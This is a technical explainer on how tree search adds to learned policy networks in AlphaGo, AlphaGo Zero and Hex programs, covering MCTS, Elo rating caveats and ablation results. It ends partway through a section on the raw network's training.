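# Search on top of learned policies in game-playing AI, and what it implies for language model reasoning

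## What a policy, a search and a playing rating are

Many of the strongest programs for Go, chess and similar board games have two parts. One is a neural network, which takes the current position and outputs, within a few thousandths of a second, a probability for each possible move. The other is a search, which examines where the likelier moves lead before the program chooses one. AlphaGo, a Go program built by the company DeepMind, had this design. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. Its networks also played well without the search. Games are a good place to measure how much search adds to a network that already plays well, because a researcher can switch the search off, or make it ten times larger, and count the wins.

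People often compare policy and search to the two systems of dual-process theory in psychology, which divides human thought into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow, conscious and explicit. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) likens a network that picks moves without lookahead to System 1 and a tree search to System 2. It also describes how human players use good intuition to pick out the lines worth studying, and how repeated study in turn improves their intuition. *Learning to Play* (2026) draws the parallel for AI more broadly, matching learning with System 1 and planning with System 2. In the version for language models, the policy corresponds to the answer a model would give at once, and the search corresponds to the chain of thought, the intermediate text the model writes before its answer.

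### Policy, value network and self-play

A policy is a function that takes the current position and assigns a probability to each legal move. In the programs discussed here, the function is a neural network. AlphaGo's first policy network learned by predicting the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions. A trained network that plays without search, usually by choosing the move with the highest probability, is called a raw network.

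A value network takes the same kind of input but outputs a single number, an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. DeepMind's Go programs put this number on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a value of v means a winning probability of (1 + v)/2. A value of +0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

In a two-player game with no chance and nothing hidden, every position has a true value under perfect play. A program could in principle find that value by following every line to the end, but chess and Go have far too many lines for this to be practical. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the typical number of legal moves as about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, and the typical length of a game as about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. For Go, that makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences.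 A policy network lets the search skip most of the moves in a position, and a value network's estimates let it stop long before the end of the game.

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. This does not require search. AlphaGo's second policy network played complete games against earlier versions of itself without lookahead. Training then raised the probability of the moves it made in games it won and lowered the probability of those it made in games it lost.

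AlphaGo Zero, a later program that started from random play and learned without human games, used search during training. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a search at every move of every self-play game. They then trained one network whose policy output predicted how often the search had tried each move and whose value output predicted who eventually won. The improved network guided the searches in the next round of games. Anthony and colleagues built a similar loop for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In both cases the network learns to output immediately what a search would have found. This is usually called amortization, or distillation of search.

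### Monte Carlo tree search

All of these programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It keeps a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move, leading to further positions. For every move a in a position s, the program stores three numbers: the prior P(s,a), which is the policy's probability for the move; the visit count N(s,a); and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions evaluated so far beneath that move. The tree grows through simulations, each a single pass from the root to a new position and back. Simulations are sometimes counted as visits or nodes. Each simulation has four steps.

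1. Select. From the root, the program keeps following the move with the highest score, down to a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N/(1+N(s,a)), where N is the total of visits so far to all moves in that position and c is a constant.
2. Expand. The program adds the new position to the tree, runs the policy on it and stores a prior for each legal move there, with all visit counts at zero.
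3. Evaluate. The program estimates the value of the new position. AlphaGo gave equal weight to its value network and to a rollout, which is a fast game played to the end from that position by a much cruder policy. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts and relied on the network's value alone.
4. Back up. The value travels back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values that have passed through it. The sign flips at each level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

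When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move at the root rather than the one with the highest Q. Visit counts are less sensitive to a single odd evaluation, which may give a move with only one or two visits a high average.

The selection score has two terms. The first, Q, favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves with a high prior P and few visits. It shrinks as the search visits a move and slowly grows as the search visits the alternatives. Move selection therefore depends almost entirely on the priors early in a search, then shifts towards the average results in Q if the search is long. The constant c sets how long this shift takes (AlphaGo used 5 against Fan Hui). Older versions of MCTS also had a bonus, but without the factor P, so it was the same for every untried move in a position.

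### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The raw network would play A. Suppose also that the evaluations, from the point of view of the player to move, are always −0.2 for A, +0.4 for B and 0 for C. Fixed values keep the arithmetic short. In a real search, the second visit to B would go one move deeper and evaluate a reply, so the average would shift. Let c be 1 and, as in AlphaGo Zero, let unvisited moves have a Q of 0. For the first simulation, take √N as 1, because N is still 0 and all three scores would otherwise tie.

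| Simulation | Visits so far (N) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |

The first simulation goes to A because it has the highest prior. It returns a value of −0.2, which lowers A's score from 0.60 to 0.10. The next five simulations go to B, although B's bonus shrinks with each visit while A's grows. By the seventh simulation A's score is slightly higher than B's, so A gets a second visit, which also returns −0.2. After eight simulations, A has 2 visits, B has 6 and C has none. The program therefore plays B instead of A, the policy's first choice.

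The correction came entirely from the evaluations, so if the value network had been wrong about B, the same eight simulations would have replaced a good move with a bad one. A small search can also miss a strong move that the policy underrates. C, with a prior of 0.1, isn't visited until the 24th simulation. To guard against this during training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter.

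In self-play with search, the network learns from the proportion of visits each move receives. In this example the proportions are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and training would push the policy's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards them. The raw network would then be more likely to choose B in similar positions without any search.

### Elo ratings and what they leave out

To find out what a search adds, one has to measure playing strength, and nearly all of this research uses the scale that Arpad Elo introduced for chess players in the late 1950s. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula for the expected score is

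1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Put as odds, every 400 points multiply them by ten. (In the AlphaGo paper Silver and colleagues print the formula with the natural exponential in place of the power of ten. The 79% that they attach to a gap of 230 points comes out only with the power of ten; the printed version would give 64%.)

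The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, and the choice of zero is arbitrary. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, set perfect play in Hex to zero, which was possible because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. An agent at −50 on that scale is nearly perfect. The AlphaGo scale is anchored to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908, and the amateur-level Go program Pachi is rated 1,298 on it. Because the two scales have different reference points, Pachi's higher rating doesn't mean that it is better at Go than Jones's best agents are at Hex.

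Ratings from two separate pools of players aren't comparable even when the game is the same. Within a single pool, the strength that a rating represents can change over time, since ratings need not move if all players improve together. In the autumn of 2020, neural-network methods made freely available chess engines much stronger. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that the share of draws in classical chess then rose from about 24% to about 28%, and that, judged by draws, a rating of 2000 afterwards corresponded to one of 2144 before. Ratings can also be inflated when a pool consists of related programs, presumably because such programs are especially good at beating players like themselves. Silver and colleagues added matches against humans to the AlphaGo Zero tournament because the ratings otherwise come out "unrealistically high due to self-play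 bias".

Frequent draws reduce the rating differences between players. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports an extreme case in international correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and consult engines, and about 95% of games between top-rated players end in a draw. If the better of two such players won the other 5% and never lost, their expected score would be 0.525, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 17 points. In 2023 the correspondence federation replaced its Elo-based system with one by Glickman in which the probability of a draw rises with the players' strength. Hex has no draws, and in AlphaGo's games of Go the second player received 7.5 points in compensation, which rules out a tied score. An Elo gain from search may therefore look smaller in chess than a comparable gain in Go or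 Hex, and increasingly so as both players approach perfect play.

The formula also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) points out that most work on Elo takes this for granted. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as a mixture of transitive and cyclic parts. Ratings are useless in a purely cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors. Chess and Go are reputed to be mostly transitive, so ratings should be more reliable there.

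But Elo needs more than transitivity, because it also assumes that the gaps in strength between players add up. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) constructs small, perfectly transitive games in which Elo ranks the players in the wrong order. In one instance of this construction, player 1 beats each of the other two players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Over one game against each opponent, player 1 scores 1.10 on average and player 2 scores 1.40. Elo ratings fitted to these results therefore rank player 2 first, even though player 1 is more likely than not to beat either opponent.

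This matters most for very large gaps. A lead of 2,000 points implies odds of 100,000 to 1, and nobody plays enough games to observe that directly. Researchers infer it through a chain of players of intermediate strength, which is accurate only to the extent that the steps add up. Even a single large step is uncertain, because a player who wins 99 games out of 100 is rated about 800 points ahead, and one more loss reduces that to about 680.

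### Computation in training and computation in play

Train-time compute is the computation used to produce a network's parameters. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation used to choose a move once training is over. Training is done once, but test-time compute is needed again for every move of every game.

Search can be part of both the training budget and the playing budget, and the amount can differ between them. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It had 5 seconds per move in the tournament that produced its published rating, and two hours per game, plus overtime, in its formal matches. Jones trained Hex agents with searches of 64 nodes, then had the same agents play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

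A player described as "without search" may still have learned from search. AlphaGo's policy networks learned from human moves and from self-play without lookahead, so when they play alone, tree search has contributed nothing to their moves. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was trained throughout to match the results of 1,600-simulation searches, and it keeps what it learned from them when search is switched off during play. The gap between this raw network and the full program therefore measures only what search during play adds to a network already trained on search results.

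## AlphaGo with its parts removed

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 combined four trained functions with a search. Silver and colleagues removed these parts in various combinations, played the resulting programs against each other, and published the ratings. The ratings show how much a policy and a search each add to the other in Go.

### Four trained functions and a search

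The human-trained policy network learned from games played on KGS, an online Go server. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The most accurate version predicted the human player's move in 57% of positions it had not seen. The best earlier result from another research group was 44%.

The rollout policy adds up weights for small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move. It predicts the human move only 24% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

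The self-play policy network started as a copy of the human-trained one and then played 1.28 million self-play games in one day. It won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human moves won 11% against Pachi. So a large search does not make a program strong if the program is poor at identifying which moves matter, and a good enough network can beat such a program with one evaluation per move.

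The value network was harder to train. When it learned from complete human games, it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game instead of evaluating the position. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games with the self-play policy and trained the network on one position from each, after which the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. This network is also a form of amortization, because a single evaluation was almost as accurate as playing many games to the end with the self-play policy and took one 15,000th of the computation.

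During a game, the search takes its priors from the human-trained policy and its evaluations from the value network and the rollouts. It does not use the self-play policy, even though that is the strongest network when played without search. The self-play policy contributed to the finished program only by generating the games used to train the value network.

On one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs at five seconds per move. A version distributed across many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match, but lost two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

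### What each part adds

The table gives the ratings from DeepMind's internal tournament. The policy network here is the one trained on human games. The programs without it used a pattern policy, which resembles the rollout policy but has more features.

| Source of the priors | No search | Search with rollouts | Search with value network | Search with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern policy | not tested | 1,457 | 1,655 | 2,077 |
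| Policy network | 1,517 | 2,416 | 2,177 | 2,890 |

The first two columns cover three of the four ways to include or leave out the policy and search. The raw network is rated 1,517 and the search without the network 1,457, but together they reach 2,416, about 900 points above either alone. The difference is even clearer in games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs of the time, rated 1,929. The raw network won 8% of these games, the search without the network won 5%, and the combination won 98%.

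Tian and Zhu (2016), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, suggest why a raw network loses. It may predict most ordinary moves correctly from local patterns and still miss the one or two moves that decide the game. Their own program at Facebook, darkforest, was weak in exactly this way, in local tactics. A search can find such moves by playing them out, provided that its policy directs simulations to them. When Tian and Zhu added a search of only 1,000 rollouts to their network, it beat the raw network in 84.8% of games, a lead of about 300 points. On KGS the raw network held a rank of 3 dan, and a version with 75,000 rollouts held 5 dan. (The amateur dan ranks run from 1 to 7, and one rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free move at the start.)

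Combining policy and search clearly gains more than the sum of their separate gains when measured by win rate against Crazy Stone, but probably not when measured in Elo points. The Elo comparison depends on a player missing from the ratings, the pattern policy without search. The combined gain exceeds the sum only if that player would be rated above 558 (1,517 + 1,457 − 2,416). GnuGo, a complete Go program that predates MCTS, is rated 431 in the same tournament, so a pattern matcher with no lookahead would probably be rated below 558.

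The bottom row allows a similar check with no entry missing. A search that gave every position the same value would play the policy's most probable move, so the raw policy network can serve as the baseline for search without evaluation. Adding the value network to this baseline gains 660 Elo points and adding rollouts gains 899, for a sum of 1,559. Adding both gains 1,373, so the two contributions are roughly additive in Elo, with some overlap. The same games look like a jump when measured by win rate, so whether deliberation appears to make capability jump depends partly on the scale used.

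The pattern policy in the top row contains some knowledge of Go, since people designed its features and training on human games set their weights. The row therefore shows search with weak guidance, and the 959 points between 1,457 and 2,416 probably understate what priors contribute. The ratings also fit some of the game results badly. The raw network won 78% of its games against the search with pattern policy and rollouts, although a gap of 60 points predicts 59%. The raw network also won 55% against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move in this tournament, although a lead of 219 points predicts 78%. Gaps of a few hundred points in the table could be off by half, but the gap of 900 is much too large to be explained by this mismatch.

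### More threads and more machines

In another tournament, at two seconds per move, DeepMind varied the number of search threads, that is, how many simulations run in parallel.

| Search threads | Elo rating | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,203 | – |
| 2 | 2,393 | 190 |
| 4 | 2,564 | 171 |
| 8 | 2,665 | 101 |
| 16 | 2,778 | 113 |
| 32 | 2,867 | 89 |

The first two doublings of the thread count gained about 180 points each on average, and the last three about 100 each. All these versions ran on the same 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, so doubling the threads made the search use more of the machine but didn't quite double the computation.

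The largest gain is from the raw network to the first row of the table. The raw network is rated 1,517, while the program running on a single thread, which has time for roughly 2,000 rollouts in two seconds, is rated 2,203. That 686-point gain is slightly more than the gain from the next five doublings of the thread count combined. The comparison is approximate because the two ratings come from different tournaments. The full program is rated 2,890 in both, although it had five seconds per move in one and two seconds in the other.

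The number of GPUs had a less regular effect. With 40 threads, AlphaGo reached 2,181 on one GPU, 2,738 on two, 2,850 on four and 2,890 on eight. Going from one to two added 557 points, presumably because a single GPU has to run both the policy and the value network and can't keep up with the search. The version with 40 threads and one GPU lost 62% of its games against the version with one thread and eight GPUs.

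The largest distributed version had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and reached a rating of 3,168. That is 278 points above the single machine, with 40 times the CPUs and 35 times the GPUs, or about 54 points per doubling. It was rated 28 points above the next largest version, which had 176 GPUs, and won 53% of the games between them. The confidence interval for that win rate runs from 39% to 67%, so the largest version may not have been stronger.

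Older Go programs show a similar pattern. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected tests of Pachi and two other programs and found that each doubling of computation added about 100 points, with the gains also shrinking as the searches grew. AlphaGo's much better networks made the program far stronger at every search size, but apparently did not much increase the gain from each further doubling.

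Just before the match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* extended the hardware trend from two seconds to about five minutes per move, on the assumption that such gains would continue. He concluded that more thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, a rating of around 3,500. Reaching that from 3,168 would take about 46 points for each of seven doublings, slightly less than the distributed versions had gained. The match could not test the forecast because DeepMind was also improving the rest of the program.

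### Which policy suits a search

One might expect that the best raw player would also be the best guide for a search. Silver and colleagues found two exceptions.

Without search, the self-play policy beat the human-trained policy in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained policy. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" presumes that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins pushes a network towards the single move it rates highest.

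The selection formula shows why this would hurt. Suppose the policy gives its favourite move a probability of 0.97, and the move's average value in the search stays at 0.5. With AlphaGo's constant of 5 and a starting value of 0 for unvisited moves, an alternative with a prior of 0.02 gets its first visit after about 100 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 12,000. This does not affect a raw player, which would play its favourite in either case. But a search may never simulate the move that would have corrected the policy's mistake.

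AlphaGo played better when the human-trained policy, rather than the stronger self-play policy, suggested moves to search. But it also played better when its value network was trained on the self-play policy's games rather than the human-trained policy's. It seems that a more varied player is a better source of moves to try, while a stronger player is a better basis for judging positions.

The other exception concerns speed. DeepMind tried larger policy networks, with more filters (pattern detectors) in each layer. It also tried averaging a network's outputs over several rotated or mirrored copies of the board. Each version played against the policy network from the match version of AlphaGo, first with both networks playing without search and then with both inside AlphaGo's search.

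| Filters and board copies | Time per evaluation | Human moves predicted | Games won raw | Games won inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192, one copy (match version) | 4.8 ms | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 256, one copy | 7.1 ms | 55.9% | 67% | 55% |
| 256, two copies | 13.9 ms | 56.5% | 67% | 38% |
| 256, four copies | 27.6 ms | 56.9% | 69% | 14% |
| 256, eight copies | 55.3 ms | 57.0% | 69% | 5% |

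The network with eight copies is the most accurate of these and won 69% of its games without search but only 5% with it. It takes more than 11 times as long per evaluation as the match version. AlphaGo's search continues with the pattern policy's probabilities as placeholders until the policy network's output arrives. It adds new positions to the tree only as fast as the GPUs can process them, so a slower network results in a smaller tree.

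Averaging over rotated and reflected copies of the board also helps the search less than it helps the network playing without search. AlphaGo already picks a random rotation or reflection for each evaluation, so averaging over many simulations smooths out the same errors without extra computation. The results would probably look different at an equal number of simulations. At equal time, a small improvement that slows each evaluation may not make up for having fewer evaluations. A smaller network with 128 filters, which took 2.8 milliseconds per evaluation, won 36% of its games without search but 53% with it.

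### Search came first in Go

In Go, search came before strong intuitive play rather than being added to it later. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts public games between humans and leading programs, faster processors hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs had no effective way to use them. The first versions of MCTS arrived in 2006 and made extra computation useful again. Programmers began to consider deep neural networks only late in 2014.

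In the years between, Go programs had simple learned policies that added up weights for patterns, much as AlphaGo's rollout policy does. A policy good enough to play well without search came last. Language models developed in the reverse order, first becoming good at producing an answer directly and later at reasoning at length before answering.

The jump in Go strength in 2015 thus came mostly from adding intuition to deliberation. Comparing AlphaGo's raw policy network, rated 1,517, with the same network inside a search shows the effect of adding deliberation to intuition. The two effects are about the same size when the search uses rollouts, since adding the network to the search gains 959 points and adding the search to the network gains 899.

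### AlphaGo and the earlier trend

Go programs had improved steadily for decades before AlphaGo. Grace (2013) estimates that they gained about one stone per year over three decades, and that around half of this progress came from better hardware. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner to superhuman play, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

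AlphaGo was about four to five years ahead of earlier programs, given this trend of one stone per year. In the tournament, one amateur rank corresponds to about 230 Elo points. The single-machine version was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone and the distributed version was 1,211 points ahead, a lead of about four or five ranks. Handicap games support this estimate. AlphaGo won 77% of the games in which Crazy Stone received four stones, which were worth three free moves under the rules used.

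AI Impacts (2015), a research group that has studied dozens of historical trends in technology, measures sudden advances by the number of years of earlier progress they represent, and looks for those above ten years. Its list of completed studies, last updated in 2021, includes chess programs and AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than its predecessors in 2012. Neither represented more than ten years of progress. Go is not on the list. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the group discusses the claim that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was such an advance, but states that it has not investigated it.

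By this measure AlphaGo was clearly ahead of the trend, but probably not by more than ten years. The estimate depends on the assumed rate of progress. Brundage notes that progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, and at half a stone per year the same lead would represent roughly eight to eleven years of progress.

Expert expectations are weaker evidence of a break. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a victory over a professional to be at least a decade away, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, repeats the point for the victory over Lee Sedol. Brundage replies that nobody had polled experts properly. About a year earlier, he had asked Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, who said superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the existing trend and predicted superhuman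 play in four years.

Brundage's main objection is that much of AlphaGo's lead might have come from larger machines, since with one GPU it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the other leading commercial program. The one-GPU version was 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone, about one amateur rank. But adding a second GPU, a modest upgrade, raises the lead to 809 points, even though AlphaGo had two seconds per move and Crazy Stone had five. At 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed about 800 times its computation to close the 961-point gap with the single-machine version, and more if its gains shrank with further doublings. The objection is stronger for the distributed version that played Fan Hui, which used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program.

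He also points out that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most earlier programs, Grace found, were made by individuals, pairs or university groups. Other teams were already making quick progress with neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016.

The opposing view is that AlphaGo broke the trend with very little that was new. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that nearly everything in AlphaGo had technical precursors, but that these would not form a smooth curve on a graph of Go strength. The ratings partly support him. AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 points. The policy network, search and rollouts, a combination Facebook was also building at the time, account for 487 of those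 points, and the value network, DeepMind's main addition, accounts for the other 474.

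## AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy networks without tree search and added search afterwards. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, used search in training only for its value network, which learned from fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned from search throughout its training. DeepMind also entered the finished network in a tournament with search switched off, which directly measures what search adds to a very strong policy.

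### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs p, the probabilities of the legal moves, and v, the value of the position. The network starts with random parameters. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe a training process that repeats four steps.

1. Play. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. The share of visits that each move receives is its search probability, π. For the first 30 moves the program picks moves at random in these proportions, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most visited move.
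2. Record. For every position, the program stores π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Train. The network learns from batches of 2,048 positions, which the program picks at random from the latest 500,000 games.
4. Compare. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one, both with search. If it wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best network and generates the next games.

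In the third step, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the player to move wins 70% of the games that reach some position, the average error is smallest when v is 0.4, the average of z, even though z is never 0.4. The last term penalises large parameters, with c set at 0.0001, to keep the network from memorising its games.

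The middle term, called the cross-entropy, is a sum over the legal moves and measures how far p is from π. In the earlier example with three moves, p was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the eight simulations gave a π of (0.25, 0.75, 0). With natural logarithms the term is 1.03, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if p equalled π. Each training step changes the network's score for a move in proportion to the difference between π and p, so B goes up by 0.45 units, A goes down by 0.35, and C goes down by 0.10 only because the short search never tried it.

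Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Search improves the policy, since its move probabilities π usually favour better moves than the network's probabilities p. Playing games to the end with search choosing the moves evaluates the improved policy. Training the network on both results then gives the next search better priors and values.

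The first full run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72. It used four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days and 29 million games. The published ratings are for this larger network.

DeepMind also trained a network of the smaller design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The moves selected by search were apparently better training data than human moves.

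### Search as a training signal

AlphaGo's self-play policy had learned only from wins and losses. That signal is crude because every move in a game is trained on the same result, so a win raises the probability of the winner's bad moves along with the good ones. Search gives each position its own training target, which can favor a good move even in a game the player lost.

Anthony and colleagues tested this difference in Hex on a 9×9 board. They had independently invented the same loop and called it Expert Iteration, with the search as the "expert" and the network as the "apprentice". Starting from one trained network, they compared Expert Iteration with the win-and-loss method that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo. With the same number of network evaluations, Expert Iteration produced stronger raw networks, and its results varied little between runs. They suggest that a search considers several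 replies to each move, so the network doesn't merely learn to beat its current opponent.

Their experiments also measured how well the network learned from search and how much it then improved the search. The starting expert was plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move, random rollouts and no network. After training on about 400,000 of its moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against it, so one network evaluation was about as good as a 10,000-simulation search. When the network then supplied priors to the same search, the new search won 97% of its games against the old one, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the old search's simulations won only 56% of games against the original, a lead of about 40 points. The network evaluations halved the search's speed, so the new search took roughly as long as the old one with twice the simulations.

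π, the search's visit proportions, is a better training target than the single move that the search chose. In a smaller comparison, networks trained on either target predicted the search's move equally often, but the one trained on π was about 50 points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, training on π penalises the network very little for preferring the slightly worse one, so the network can be more accurate where the choice matters.

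AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as this Hex program. The Hex program still won 59% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an early version of MoHex, while running a tenth as many simulations per move as its opponent.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) applied the method to these three games under the name AlphaZero. The loss is the same, except that z can be 0 for a draw, so v estimates the expected result. AlphaZero drops the 400-game comparison and always plays with its latest network. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it doesn't use the symmetries of the Go board to turn each training position into eight. It still won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155 and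 lost 6.

While AlphaZero trained, 5,000 TPUs generated the games and 16 newer ones updated the network, so nearly all of the training compute went into search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) found in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that during play, AlphaZero's rating rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's, although it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

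### The raw network and the full program

DeepMind ran a tournament at five seconds per move to produce AlphaGo Zero's published ratings. The raw network took part by playing the move it gave the highest probability.

| Program | Search during play | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | no | not stated | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
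| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Fan is the distributed version that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Master has the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games, and it kept the older program's rollouts and hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

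Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network. Without search, the network chooses each move in a single pass, yet it is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search to defeat a professional about two years earlier. The Elo formula predicts that the raw network would win about 37% of games between them. It is also 165 points above the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015, which had five seconds to search per move.

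Search added 2,130 rating points in AlphaGo Zero, compared with 1,373 in AlphaGo, where it used both rollouts and the value network, even though a better policy leaves fewer mistakes for search to correct. AlphaGo Zero's much better value estimate probably explains part of the difference. Switching search off also removes the network's value output, because the raw player uses only the policy. The 2,130 points therefore include the benefit of any position evaluation that isn't reflected in the policy's choice of move. Another part of the difference may come from the rating scale, which is least reliable at the top.

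### What a gap of 2,130 points means

Taken literally, a lead of 2,130 Elo points implies odds of 10^(2,130/400), or about 211,000 to 1. If a game takes 150 moves and the full program spends five seconds on each of its moves, the raw network would win about once every two and a half years of continuous play.

No direct match could establish such odds, so the gap depends on the players in between. The raw network is 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which is 595 below AlphaGo Lee, which is 1,119 below AlphaGo Master, which is 327 below AlphaGo Zero. A separate match at long time controls supports the last figure. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 points.

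The step of 1,119 points is the least well supported, because it implies odds of about 630 to 1. A player that far behind may lose every game of a long match, and a clean sweep sets only a minimum for the gap. For example, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee shows with 95% confidence that it led by about 600 points or more, but the result fits a lead of 1,000 points about as well as one of 2,000. The exact rating then depends on games against other opponents and on the assumptions of the statistical method.

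The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol anchor only the lower part of the scale, while the ratings of 4,858 and 5,185 rest on games between related programs. The raw network is rated 684 points below AlphaGo Lee, and the clean sweep supports a further 600, for a total of nearly 1,300. The true gap is very probably above 1,000 points, but the ratings are too uncertain to give much weight to the difference between, say, 1,800 and 2,130.

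As a rough estimate, the search that produced this gap used 10,000 to 20,000 times as many evaluations per move as the raw network. With the smaller network of the three-day run, 1,600 simulations took 0.4 seconds, a rate that would allow 20,000 in five seconds. The tournament network was about twice as deep, so 10,000 may be closer. The hardware may also have differed, and AlphaGo Zero keeps the relevant part of its tree from one move to the next.

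That is 13 or 14 doublings, averaging about 150 to 160 Elo points each. In AlphaGo, the gain per doubling of search threads shrank from 190 points to 89. AlphaGo Zero's gains probably shrank similarly, with the early doublings worth well over 150 points and the last ones much less. How much more training a raw network would need for the same gain is a separate question, discussed later with poker.

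### A raw network trained on search

The raw network's rating of 3,055 still reflects search, because the network learned from search results during training. If its 29 million training games averaged 150 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, it learned from the results of about seven trillion simulations.

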